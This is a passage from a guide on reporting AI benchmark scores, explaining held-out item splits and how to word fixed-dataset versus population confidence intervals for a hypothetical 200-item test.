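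To avoid selection effects, the Network also suggests that evaluators use 70–80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score. This widens the population interval. On a 200-item test with a score of 70%, it leaves 40 to 60 items for the final score, and the single-run margin grows from 6.4 points to between 12 and 14. The wider interval is more trustworthy because the evaluator hasn't tuned anything on those items. The Network adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that a large benchmark can use a much smaller share for tuning.

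### How to word the result

A reader can tell the two intervals apart only if the report says what would change on a repeat. It should also name the version of the dataset, the number of items and of answers per item, and anything that stayed fixed, such as the prompt, harness or judge. For the made-up 200-item test with ten answers per item, a fixed-dataset interval could read:

> With the published prompt, the model's expected score on the 200 items in version 1.0 is 70%. The 95% confidence interval for reruns on these items is 68.2% to 71.8%, based on ten answers per item.

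And a population interval could read:

> With the published prompt, the model's expected score on new items from the same writers, instructions and filters is 70% (95% confidence interval: 66.7% to 73.3%, from 200 independently written items with ten answers each).
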